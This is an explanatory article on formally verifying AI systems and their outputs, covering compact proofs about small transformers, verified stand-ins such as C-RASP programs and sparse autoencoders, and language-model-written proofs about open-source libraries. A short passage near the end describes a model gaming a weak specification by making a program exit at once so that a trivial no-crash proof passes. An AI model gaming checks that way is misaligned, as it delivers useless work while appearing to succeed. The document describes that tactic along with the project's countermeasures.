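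Each proof has two parts. The first is a general theorem that a certain computation on the weights never returns more than the model's true accuracy, for any weights. The second is running that computation on a particular transformer. The theorem only has to be proved once, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation.

The simplest computation runs the transformer on every sequence. It gives the exact accuracy and takes about $2^{47}$ (140 trillion) operations. Each additional number in the input multiplies the number of sequences by 64, so Gross and colleagues chose K = 4, the longest input for which this computation was feasible.

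### How understanding shortens the proof

The transformer attends more to larger numbers. Raising a number by one raises its attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies its weight by about 3.4. For the input 20, 5, 21, 18, the weights are about 76% for 21, 22% for 20 and 2% for 18, with almost nothing for 5. The head then copies what it attends to, so 21 gets the highest score as an answer. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the effect of position on attention, accuracy stayed practically the same.

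A verifier can use this structure to skip most sequences. For the sequence 7, 30, 12, 9, it might need to check whether the right answer, 30, scores higher than a particular wrong answer. Attention computes a weighted average, so with a single head, as in Feng and Stiller's model, the result depends on the sign of a sum with one contribution per number. Suppose that 30 and 9 together contribute −5, 7 contributes 1 and 12 contributes 2, and that a negative total means the right answer scores higher. The total is −2, which is the average of the totals for 7, 30, 7, 9 (−3) and 12, 30, 12, 9 (−1). If the right answer scores higher in both of those sequences, it must also score higher in the mixed one.

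Checking sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other) is therefore enough. The proof assumes the worst order to allow for the small effects of position. The number of cases grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, and the computation takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force. The proof shows that average accuracy is at least 95.3%. The model may still be right on the remaining sequences, because the proof does not count a sequence as correct if any of its simplified versions might fail.

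The shorter proof saves much more computation on longer inputs. With 20 numbers there are $64^{20}$ sequences, or about $10^{36}$, and brute force would take roughly $2^{70}$ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The shorter proof took less than two minutes and showed an average accuracy of 88.4%.

### What the shortest proofs lose

To shorten the proof further, Gross and colleagues stopped checking each possible third number separately. Numbers well below the largest get little attention, so one worst case can cover all of them. The necessary gap is usually between 1 and 5, and the proof counts a sequence as an error if another number is closer to the largest than that.

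The proof also saves time by bounding parts of the calculation separately, which causes the same problem as bounding $x$ and $x/2$ separately. Suppose one part is roughly $y$ and another is roughly $-y$, where $y$ runs from 0 to 10. Their sum is always close to 0, but their separate minimums add up to about −10. If the first part varies mainly with $y$, one can move its average for each $y$ into the second part before taking the minimums, so that the large terms cancel. This doubled the accuracy the proof could guarantee.

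These are the results for six of the 102 strategies, averaged over the 151 transformers:

| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| At most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| One worst case for all small numbers | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| The same without moving averages | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |
| Attention scores simplified to one pattern | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
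| More parts simplified, errors bounded matrix by matrix | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

The last two strategies take no fewer operations than the third here. Their advantage would appear only with a larger vocabulary.

A guarantee of 70% accuracy is of little use for a transformer that is right 99.9% of the time. However, the proofs divide the sequences into groups and bound each group separately, so they also show where the guarantee is strong. The theorems concern real numbers, but the computations use floating-point arithmetic, so the proofs do not cover rounding. Gross and colleagues left that gap for later work.

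The bounds also measure how well someone understands the network. The fifth strategy assumes that attention scores follow a single pattern, rising with the size of the number attended to, and it tended to prove stronger bounds for transformers that fit this pattern better. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs mainly as a way to judge explanations of networks, because a wrong or vague explanation gives a poor bound.

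### Small errors that add up

The transformer's attention scores form a 64-by-64 matrix that is the product of four other matrices. A single pattern accounts for almost all of the scores. Gross and colleagues removed the main components from each of the four matrices and found that the rest looked like random noise.

In the transformer they studied most closely, this noise changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. Raising a number by one adds about 7 to its score, so the noise does little harm. But calculating the 1.85 figure requires multiplying the four leftover matrices together, which a short proof is supposed to avoid.

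One can instead bound each leftover matrix and multiply the bounds. The result is about 43, equivalent to six steps in value, if each bound is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a list of numbers. The result is 2,732 if each bound is the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which takes less computation. Going from 0 to 63 adds only about 440 to the score, so a bound of 2,732 can't even show that the transformer scores 63 higher than 0. A more careful method, which compares the entries within each row, gives 5.67.

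These bounds are large because they allow for the noise in each matrix lining up with the noise in the next in the worst possible way. If 100 errors are each 1 or −1 at random, their sum usually lies between −20 and 20, but a proof that uses only their sizes has to allow for a sum of 100. In a deep network the problem repeats at every layer. Even the careful method overestimates the noise by a factor of three, and ten such steps in a row would overestimate it by a factor of 59,000.

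Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation a person could understand for why such errors don't build up. They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of bounding the worst case. Such an estimate would not be a proof, and someone could deliberately choose weights that make it wrong.

Researchers have since applied compact proofs to transformers that do modular addition, which is addition on a clock face, and related operations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), these proofs gave useful bounds on harder tasks, and more detailed explanations gave better bounds. The main obstacle to using them on larger models is that people still write the proofs by hand. The paper proposes basing them on a crosscoder, a second network trained to describe the transformer's internal activity with a few active features. Crosscoders trained with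 an extra penalty kept a significant share of the model's performance when each neuron could use only its strongest feature on each input. This experimental result makes a shorter proof more plausible but doesn't bound the model's accuracy.

### When a proof about a stand-in carries over

A crosscoder and the single pattern of attention scores in the short proofs are both stand-ins, simpler models that researchers analyse in place of the original. The short proofs still hold for the real transformer because they include a bound on everything the pattern leaves out.

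The same rule applies to every stand-in. Let $f(x)$ be a number that the original network computes from the input $x$, and $g(x)$ the corresponding number from the stand-in. If

$$|f(x) - g(x)| \le \delta \quad \text{and} \quad g(x) \le c - \delta \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in } E,$$

then $f(x) \le c$ for every $x$ in E. Suppose a model leaks a secret when its score is above 0. If the stand-in's score never exceeds −0.3 and the two scores never differ by more than 0.2, the real score never exceeds −0.1 and the model is safe. If they can differ by 0.5, the proof about the stand-in settles nothing.

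For a model that answers just yes or no, the stand-in only has to accept every text the original accepts. If the stand-in accepts no harmful text, neither does the original. The stand-in may also accept other texts, although these can cause false alarms.

Either way, somebody has to prove the relation for every input in E, because testing a sample could miss a rare prompt on which only the original leaks.

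### C-RASP programs

C-RASP, a small language whose programs combine information by counting tokens, predicts fairly well which tasks transformers learn, so its programs are natural stand-ins for transformers. Jiang, Hague and colleagues built the first automatic verifier for C-RASP programs in *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (2026).

One of their examples recognises balanced brackets. It accepts `[[][]]` and rejects `[]][`. In slightly simplified notation, the program is:

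```
opened = number of [ so far
closed = number of ] so far
bad    = opened < closed
good   = (bad has never been true) and (opened = closed)
```

The program evaluates these rules at every position and accepts the text if `good` is true at the end. On `[]][` it computes:

| Symbol | opened | closed | bad | good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[` | 1 | 0 | no | no |
| `]` | 1 | 1 | no | yes |
| `]` | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
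| `[` | 2 | 2 | no | no |

The text contains equally many brackets of each kind, but the program rejects it because a bracket closed before it had opened.

Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for control software in embedded systems. A Lustre program computes a new value for each variable at every tick of a clock, so each position in the text becomes one tick. Counting requires only the previous value:

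```
opened = (0 -> pre(opened)) + (if input = 0 then 1 else 0)
closed = (0 -> pre(closed)) + (if input = 1 then 1 else 0)
bad    = opened < closed
faults = (0 -> pre(faults)) + (if bad then 1 else 0)
good   = (faults = 0) and (opened = closed)
```

Here 0 stands for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one. The expression `0 -> pre(opened)` means 0 at the first tick and the previous value of `opened` after that.

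Kind 2, an existing verifier for Lustre, then checks whether a condition holds at every tick for every input. It can prove conditions for texts of any length because it doesn't check the texts one by one. Suppose we want to prove that the bracket program never accepts a text with an odd number of symbols. Every tick adds one to either `opened` or `closed`, so their sum always equals the length so far. If the program accepts, the two counts are equal, so the length is even. When a condition is false, Kind 2 returns a text that violates it.

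To compare two C-RASP programs, Jiang and colleagues run both on the same input and have Kind 2 check that they always give the same verdict at the end. They used this to simplify programs. A random search looks for a smaller program that agrees with the original on a list of examples, and Kind 2 checks whether the two agree on every text. If they don't, the text on which they differ joins the list and the search continues. These are some of the total running times:

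| Texts the program should accept | Rounds | Search | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| an even number of a's and nothing else | 4 | 1.0 s | 10.0 s |
| one letter at least as common as the other | 9 | 4.8 s | 19.9 s |
| balanced brackets | 21 | 27.7 s | 41.7 s |
| a's, then as many b's, then as many c's | 22 | 88.7 s | 42.4 s |

The method succeeded within 300 seconds on 15 of 18 tasks. The general problem is undecidable, so no time limit would be long enough for every C-RASP program.

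The verification step matters even for such small programs. When Jiang and colleagues searched for a bracket program using only 1,000 labelled examples, the program they found was right on 99.5% of held-out texts. Comparing it with the correct program would have exposed the error and produced a text on which the program fails.

None of these proofs carries over to a trained transformer. The search learns each program from examples of the task, not from a transformer's weights, so there is no bound on the difference between the program and a transformer. The known translations from transformers to C-RASP apply only to a class of idealised transformers, and Jiang and colleagues know of no method that extracts a C-RASP program from a trained one.

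A transformer and the C-RASP program for the same task can behave very differently. Jiang and colleagues also trained transformers on many of the tasks. On texts that should contain an even number of a's and nothing else, the transformer was right 69% of the time for up to 50 symbols and 53% for 101 to 150 symbols. Kind 2 can prove that the C-RASP program for this task is correct on every text, but the proof is no evidence about the transformer. On majority, one of the easiest tasks, the transformer was right 97.7% of the time on the longest texts, so it still disagrees with the program on some inputs.

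If a short C-RASP program performs the whole task, a developer can run that program instead of the transformer. Proofs about stand-ins would be most valuable for tasks such as conversation, where nobody can write such a program.

### Weighted automata

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* starts from a transformer, but an idealised one with only one layer. A weighted automaton assigns a number, such as a probability, to every text by multiplying the numbers on its arrows along each path through the text and adding up the results.

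The first step is to rewrite attention as a calculation that reads one token at a time. An attention head computes a weighted average, which a program can do by keeping two running totals, one of the weights and one of the weighted values. But the weights depend on the last token, which the program has not reached yet, so the construction takes that token as known from the start. Otherwise, the program would need a separate pair of totals for each possible last token.

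The second step builds the table of beginnings and endings, in which each entry is the model's output for the two joined together. For example, suppose the model counts the a's in texts made of a's and b's:

| Beginning | no ending | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The third row repeats the first, and every row of a larger table would be a combination of the first two. By a classic theorem, the smallest weighted automaton for a function has as many states as its table has independent rows. So two states are enough here, one that always holds 1 and one that holds the count.

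Attention computes averages, so a single attention head can compute the share of a's in a text exactly, but a finite weighted automaton can only approximate it. The shares can be arranged in a table with a row for each beginning of a text and a column for each continuation. For $i$ a's followed by $j$ b's, the entry is $i/(i+j)$, and each additional row in this part of the table is linearly independent of those before it. A finite weighted automaton can produce only finitely many linearly independent rows, so none can match the model on texts of every length.

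The paper bounds the error of such an approximation for texts up to a chosen length θ. The method builds the automaton from a simplified table that has only as many independent rows as the automaton has states. If this table is within a distance η of the real one, the error on each text is at most η times a factor that depends on θ, the vocabulary and the number of states. The paper calls this factor polynomial but gives no formula, so one cannot yet calculate a δ for the transfer rule.

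The table also takes more computation than it saves. To compute the numbers on the arrows, the method needs a further table for each token, with that token inserted between the beginning and the ending. Filling all the tables requires running the model on every text of up to $2\theta + 1$ tokens. With a vocabulary of only two tokens and θ = 10, that is 4,194,303 texts, while the error bound covers only the 2,047 texts of up to ten tokens, which could all have been checked directly.

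The paper also proposes a statistical test of whether a language model and a given automaton produce texts with similar probabilities. The test needs only samples of the model's output, so it could be used on a chatbot whose weights are secret. Suppose the test shows that the differences in probability, added up over all texts, come to at most 0.01. The chance of any particular kind of answer then differs by at most half a percentage point. If the test result is right and the automaton never writes a certain secret, the model writes it at most 0.5% of the time.

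This would be a useful transfer rule for properties such as BEAVER's, which limit how often bad answers occur. But the number of samples also grows exponentially with θ. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and texts of up to four tokens, the formula gives around $10^{17}$ samples.

### Sparse replacement networks

Researchers who study large language models often use stand-ins for individual layers. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, represents each token by a list of 768 numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that converts this list into 24,576 features, only a few dozen of which are active, and is trained to reconstruct the list from them. The features are easier to interpret than the numbers, and another language model gives each one a label, such as "mold growth", based on texts that activate it. A transcoder is similar but is trained to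 reproduce the output of a layer's feed-forward step.

An auditor could read the labels to check whether a model is processing something dangerous. This works only if the replacement network matches the real layer. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), Ladner and Althoff give an example from Google's Gemma 2 in which a user asks how to culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features for the word "culture" concerned biology. In the region defined by harmless changes of wording, such as replacing "someone" with "somebody", Ladner and Althoff found a point where all four dropped out of the top eight. However, the point is a list of numbers and, like the corner (4, 1) in the chatbot example, may not correspond to any sentence.

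To measure the mismatch, they verify a property to which the transfer rule applies directly. For each sentence, they run GPT-2 on a set of rewordings, record the list of numbers at one layer, and compute the smallest box that contains all the recorded lists. They then look for the smallest δ such that, everywhere in the box, the replacement network differs from the real layer by at most δ in each of the 768 numbers.

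The verifier uses bound propagation on both networks at once. It subtracts one network's formulas from the other's before computing the range of the difference, so whatever the two have in common cancels. For GPT-2, the search for δ typically took a little over a minute per sentence and layer on a laptop. A second search looks for points where the networks differ most, which gives a lower limit for δ.

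### The verified gap on GPT-2

At layer 1, the verifier typically proved that the sparse autoencoder was off by less than 1, which is about as much as the model's own numbers vary when an attacker changes the wording. The bound rose steeply in later layers. The differences found by the second search also rose, so the verifier's weakness does not fully explain the growth. Ladner and Althoff consider the later layers arguably too inaccurate for meaningful interpretations.

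They then retrained the layer 6 autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the set of differences that the verifier computes. This cut the typical verified bound by about 90%, to around 50. For comparison, the boxes at that layer typically extend only 0.69 in each direction. A quarter of the test sentences still had bounds above 870.

The benefit depends on the size of the box. Ladner and Althoff also tested boxes with the same radius for every sentence. These are the median bounds at layer 6:

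| Radius | Original autoencoder | Trained for verification |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11.0 | 30.4 |
| 0.05 | 67.7 | 40.3 |
| 0.1 | 320 | 94.6 |
| 0.5 | 51,200 | 18,102 |

For the smallest box, the training nearly tripled the bound, probably because the autoencoder became less accurate on ordinary inputs in exchange for being more stable on unusual ones.

Training also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which makes the result easier to read. But the verifier could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they stay among the top 20 throughout the box. The autoencoder may not be the only reason this number is so low. GPT-2 itself changed its most probable next token for 21% of rewordings that replaced a single word with a synonym, so some of its internal numbers should probably change too.

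Unlike the other two stand-ins, these replacement networks come with a proven numerical bound on how much they differ from part of a real language model. Ladner and Althoff obtained such bounds for four other models, including Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The bound holds for one layer at a time and for the lists of numbers inside its box. Later layers can amplify the difference, so the bound doesn't limit how much the final answer would change if the replacement network took the layer's place.

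### Why the whole model is out of reach

Each box is built from generated rewordings, so a new rewording may fall outside it. To cover every allowed prompt, the verifier would have to track a region of prompts through all twelve layers of GPT-2. Verifiers can bound attention, but the bounds become too wide to be useful after a few layers.

Ladner and Althoff propose verifying one block at a time, where a block is an attention step and the feed-forward step after it. If every possible output of one block lies inside the box of inputs covered by the next block's proof, the separate proofs combine into a proof about the whole model. At layer 6, the boxes are still about five times too small for this.

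Larger boxes would close the gap between blocks, but they also weaken the bounds. In the table above, increasing the radius from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the bound from 95 to about 18,000, even after training. Ladner and Althoff also suggest spending more computation on tighter ranges and retraining the language model itself so that its blocks amplify small changes less. Retraining seems the more promising of the two, although the proof would then apply to the new model and not to the GPT-2 that people already use.

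Even if the replacement network matched the original model exactly at every layer, its feature labels would not be a complete safety check. The network may have no feature for a dangerous concept, and an auditor who reads its features would then see no warning.

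## Software written by language models and checked by proof

Developers can also prove properties of what a network produces without verifying the network itself. When a language model writes or repairs a program, S can be the program alone, as when Dalrymple and colleagues proposed verifying an AI's plans instead of the AI. Programming languages and processors have exact semantics, so S is already expressed in a formalism.

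Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes the largest attempt at this so far, a collaboration with the formal-methods company Theorem. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 human-written open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse, and fixed bugs it found along the way.

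### What the proofs establish

All 123 libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it random bytes and watching for crashes. For each library, developers had already written at least one harness, a short program that passes the bytes to some of the library's functions. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how 239 such harnesses were turned into theorems.

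A compiler first turns the library and its harness into one program for RISC-V, a processor design with a published instruction set. For C and C++ code, the compiler also inserts checks that make the program crash if it touches memory it shouldn't, so that silent errors become visible. Software then generates a theorem from the machine code and formal descriptions of the processor and Linux. The theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed internal check. This must hold for every reply from the operating system and every arrangement of memory that the formal descriptions allow.

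Nobody has to write S, E or Φ by hand for each library. One proof covers every possible input, and the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The 64 MB limit is adjustable, but raising it requires generating the theorem and proving it again. The work exposed hundreds of bugs, including some that random testing is unlikely to find because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes.

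The theorem describes a simplified computer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), each program runs as a single thread with a fixed memory budget and contains all its library code in one file. Most people run these libraries with a different version of the standard C library and on other processors, where the machine code can be very different. In Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026), a routine that tests whether two pieces of text are equal has 14 instructions on RISC-V and 316 on a common desktop and server processor.

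Leip's team has proved a security property of a complete program for that second kind of processor. The proof assumes that the program runs on the exact processor model in the team's test machine and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

### Twenty person-years and a few weeks

The usual benchmark for such work is seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls the hardware). Lim and colleagues estimate that it took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify. Donaldson (2026) reports that the kernel has 8,700 lines of code and the whole proof development about 200,000. When the team later added one feature, updating the proofs took about another person-year.

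In a project that Anthropic said took a few weeks, Claude wrote 180 million lines of proof (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). A typical program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

The comparison makes the newer project look stronger than it is, because the seL4 proofs show that the kernel does what its specification requires, while a library that always returned the wrong answer could still satisfy the no-crash theorem. Some of Claude's proofs show more than the absence of crashes. Several harnesses also test that compressing and then decompressing a file gives back the original, so a proof that these harnesses never fail also proves that the original is always recovered. OpenNET reports that Claude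 also proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a widely used compression format, conforms to the published standard.

Proving even the weaker property used to take too much work for most projects. Donaldson worked on formal methods for twelve years, then moved to random testing, largely because proofs didn't scale. Donaldson now describes the models of late 2025 as a step change in writing proofs.

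### Finding a proof and checking one

Seshia and colleagues asked for formalisms that ideally have decision procedures, but most interesting questions about programs with unlimited memory are undecidable. The memory and input limits make Anthropic's question decidable in principle, but each program has far too many possible states to check them all.

In a proof assistant, a program such as Rocq or Lean, a person or a language model writes a proof, and a small checker tests whether every step follows by fixed rules. The checker doesn't have to find the proof, so it needs no decision procedure and can confirm a proof even when the statement belongs to an undecidable class.

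A corrected version of an example by Lim and colleagues shows the difference between finding and checking. A library holds a block of data with $c$ bytes and remembers a position $p$, the number of bytes it has already handed out. When another program asks for $n$ bytes, the library copies

$$k = \min(n, c - p)$$

bytes and moves the position to $p + k$. The property is that it never copies anything beyond the end of the block, however often the other program asks.

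Somebody has to notice that $0 \le p \le c$ always holds, and the rest is arithmetic. The condition holds at the start, where $p = 0$. If it holds before a request, then $k \le c - p$, so the copy ends at $p + k \le c$, inside the block, and the condition still holds afterwards. By induction, this short proof covers any number of requests of any size.

Finding a condition like $0 \le p \le c$ is the creative part, and language models can now do much of it. A model may propose nine useless conditions before a good one, but the checker rejects them. *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026) gives this as the main reason language models suit the job. Once the statement is right, only the existence of a proof matters, so nobody has to read the 600,000 lines or trust the model that wrote them.

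People still have to trust the theorem's wording, the descriptions of the processor and operating system, and the checker with the computer it runs on. These are much smaller than the proofs, and many proofs share the last two, but mistakes in them can matter. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. Five days after its publication, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) showed a nonsensical proof, short enough for a screenshot, that Lean marked as correct. The fault was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the core checker, and Lean's developers have fixed it.

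Proof search also has a limit that better models cannot remove. For any sound proof checker, some programs run forever but have no proof of this that the checker accepts. If every such program had a proof, a computer could run any given program while checking all possible proofs, shortest first. Eventually either the program would stop or a proof that it runs forever would turn up. The computer could therefore decide whether any program halts, which no algorithm can do.

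The resulting verifier is sound but incomplete, like verifiers for neural networks. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing the specifications it could not prove.

### Why trained weights are harder

The program that runs a language model is ordinary code, and a proof that it never crashes could hold for any weights. Donaldson's new ARIA-funded project, Keystone, aims to build verified software for serving language models. But the model's output depends on the weights, and there is much less knowledge on which to base a proof about them.

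Programmers divide code into functions, each with a purpose. Verifiers usually exploit this, as Li and Song (2026) describe in *Natural Language based Specification and Verification*. Each function gets a precondition, which callers must meet, and a postcondition, which the function must deliver. The verifier checks each function on the assumption that the functions it calls meet their postconditions, so it never has to consider the whole program at once.

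Training doesn't specify what one layer should pass to the next, so a prover would have to find a condition that holds after a given layer for every prompt and is strong enough for the rest of the proof. Ladner and Althoff's boxes are candidates for such conditions, but the boxes for successive blocks can't yet be chained into one proof.

Language models could still help prove properties of other models by analyzing their weights and taking over the manual work behind proofs like those of Gross and colleagues. The same kind of checker could then verify the proofs. However, a language model could not produce a short proof where none exists, and if NP and co-NP differ, some models that never reveal a secret have no short proof of this.

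Programs can encode the same hard formulas, so the worst case is no better for code. But a programmer usually has a reason to believe that code is safe, and a proof can make that reason explicit. Training rewards a network for its outputs, regardless of whether such a reason exists. A network might avoid a certain answer on every prompt even though no proof of this is much shorter than checking every prompt.

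Code is also easier to repair than a neural network. If a library reads past the end of a buffer, Claude can change a few lines and prove that the new version never does. When a prompt makes a network leak a secret, developers usually retrain it, which changes many weights and can disrupt behaviour that was fine before.

### What a checker cannot notice

In the original example by Lim and colleagues, a bug in the library limits a request to the size of the whole block, $\min(n, c)$, instead of the space that remains. On the first request, the two are equal because nothing has been handed out yet. But if the block has 64 bytes and another program asks for 40 bytes twice, the second copy starts at byte 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end.

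The harness in the example opens the block, reads once and closes it. The theorem "this program never crashes on any input up to 64 MB" is therefore true, and its proof is correct. The library is still unsafe for any program that reads in pieces, which is how people normally use such libraries.

Lim and colleagues propose replacing these tests with harnesses that turn the input bytes into an arbitrary sequence of requests. The harness has to exclude requests that break the library's rules, such as reading from a block after closing it, because a crash would then be the caller's fault. They released such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge. Proofs about them are harder because the number of requests has no fixed limit, and the prover has to find conditions like $0 \le p \le c$ that remain true after every request.

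Other bugs don't cause crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks the unwritten rules about how it should work, which rarely triggers a failure that automated tools detect. For example, a login routine that accepts an empty password still ends normally.

A language model that searches for proofs may also exploit a weak specification. For example, if the specification only requires that a program never crash, the model could make the program exit at once, and the checker would accept the proof even though the program is useless. To discourage this, the Anthropic project penalised changes to the libraries, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a change affects, and audited a log of every change.

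Some failures come from reading too much into the word "verified". SP1 Hypercube produces cryptographic evidence that another program ran correctly. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct, announced a project to verify all the system's core components. Gunton (2026), in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, discusses a bug discovered later and explains that the proofs had established strong properties only for certain parts.

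### How well models write specifications

Language models might write the specifications too. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested this on 164 short programming problems. In one, a program must sort the items at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on, and leave the others where they are, so the list 5, 1, 2, 3 becomes 3, 1, 2, 5.

A correct specification for sorting the items at every third position needs three conditions: the output contains the same items as the input, the items at the other positions haven't moved, and the items at every third position are in order. Without the first condition, a verifier could certify a program that destroys data, such as one that replaces the first and last items of a four-item list with zeros and returns 0, 1, 2, 0.

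For each problem, six models received a description and a correct program, and had to write a specification in Rocq. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepts every correct example (about 756 per problem on average) and could not prove that it accepts any of ten wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, passing on 46 problems (28.05%), and DeepSeek-V3.1 did worst, passing on two (1.22%).

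These scores probably understate the quality of the specifications, because a failed proof counts against a specification even if it is right. The researchers also wrote their own specifications for all 164 problems, which took several person-weeks. Even the best prover, again Gemini, could prove for only 50 of the problems that these specifications accept all the correct examples. The test may also miss specifications that are too permissive, since ten wrong outputs are a small sample. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so current ones may well do better.

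Models also have more difficulty with larger programs. Li and Song cite a benchmark on which models that had verified over 58% of single functions verified only 3.69% of programs with several functions. Claude's proofs about the libraries involve far larger programs, but software generated the specifications for those proofs from tests that people had written.

Li and Song leave the specifications in English, such as "p must not have been previously freed", and let a language model judge whether the code meets them. This makes specifications easier to write, and it helped on several groups of test programs. But the model's judgement replaces the small checker, so the result is no longer a proof.

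People who use language models for real verification projects report that the main difficulty is defining what to prove. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, most of the human effort went into revising Claude's definitions until an auditor could read them. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, also find that the difficulty has moved from proofs to specifications and formal models. They consider unsupervised runs very good at finding bugs, but not yet able to establish that code is correct.

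One remedy is to reuse a specification. Every translation of code from one language to another, for example, must mean the same as the original. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a method in which people define this kind of requirement once and software generates the specification for each case.

Existing software can also serve as the standard. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice its main implementation, CPython, defines the language. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude copy CPython's functions into Lean and tested each copy against the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before proving anything about it. So far 4,071 functions, about 16% of the total, have passed a review by a second agent. The work led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory. Testing can catch a wrong description of S before anyone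 spends effort on proofs, though it cannot guarantee that a copy is exact.

### Outputs with exact rules

This approach works best in mathematics. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. A reader can compare that sentence, and the definitions it uses, with the formal statement without reading the 13 million lines of proof.

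Checking code by proof works well when the requirement is general, such as never crashing, or when a standard already exists, as for zlib. It works less well for a program like a holiday planner, where much of what the customer wants is unwritten.

Structured actions, which a model takes by filling in a form with fixed fields, are another good case for proof. Like the mail program that sends only to listed addresses, a payment program can accept only listed accounts. It can also reject any payment that would take the day's total above €500. The condition "the total so far is at most 500" plays the same role as $0 \le p \le c$. A proof about this program doesn't show that a payment was wise, or that whoever compiled the list typed the account numbers correctly. If the action moves a robot arm, the proof also needs a model of the physical surroundings, which raises the same difficulties as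 modeling the road.

Advice sometimes contains a part that a proof can check. If a model calculates a dose from a patient's weight, a proof can establish that the arithmetic follows the formula, but not that the formula suits the patient or that the patient gave the weight in the unit the formula expects. Most conversation has no such part. A model can write a Lean proof about a sorting routine, but nobody can state as a theorem that its reply to someone asking whether to leave their husband is good advice.
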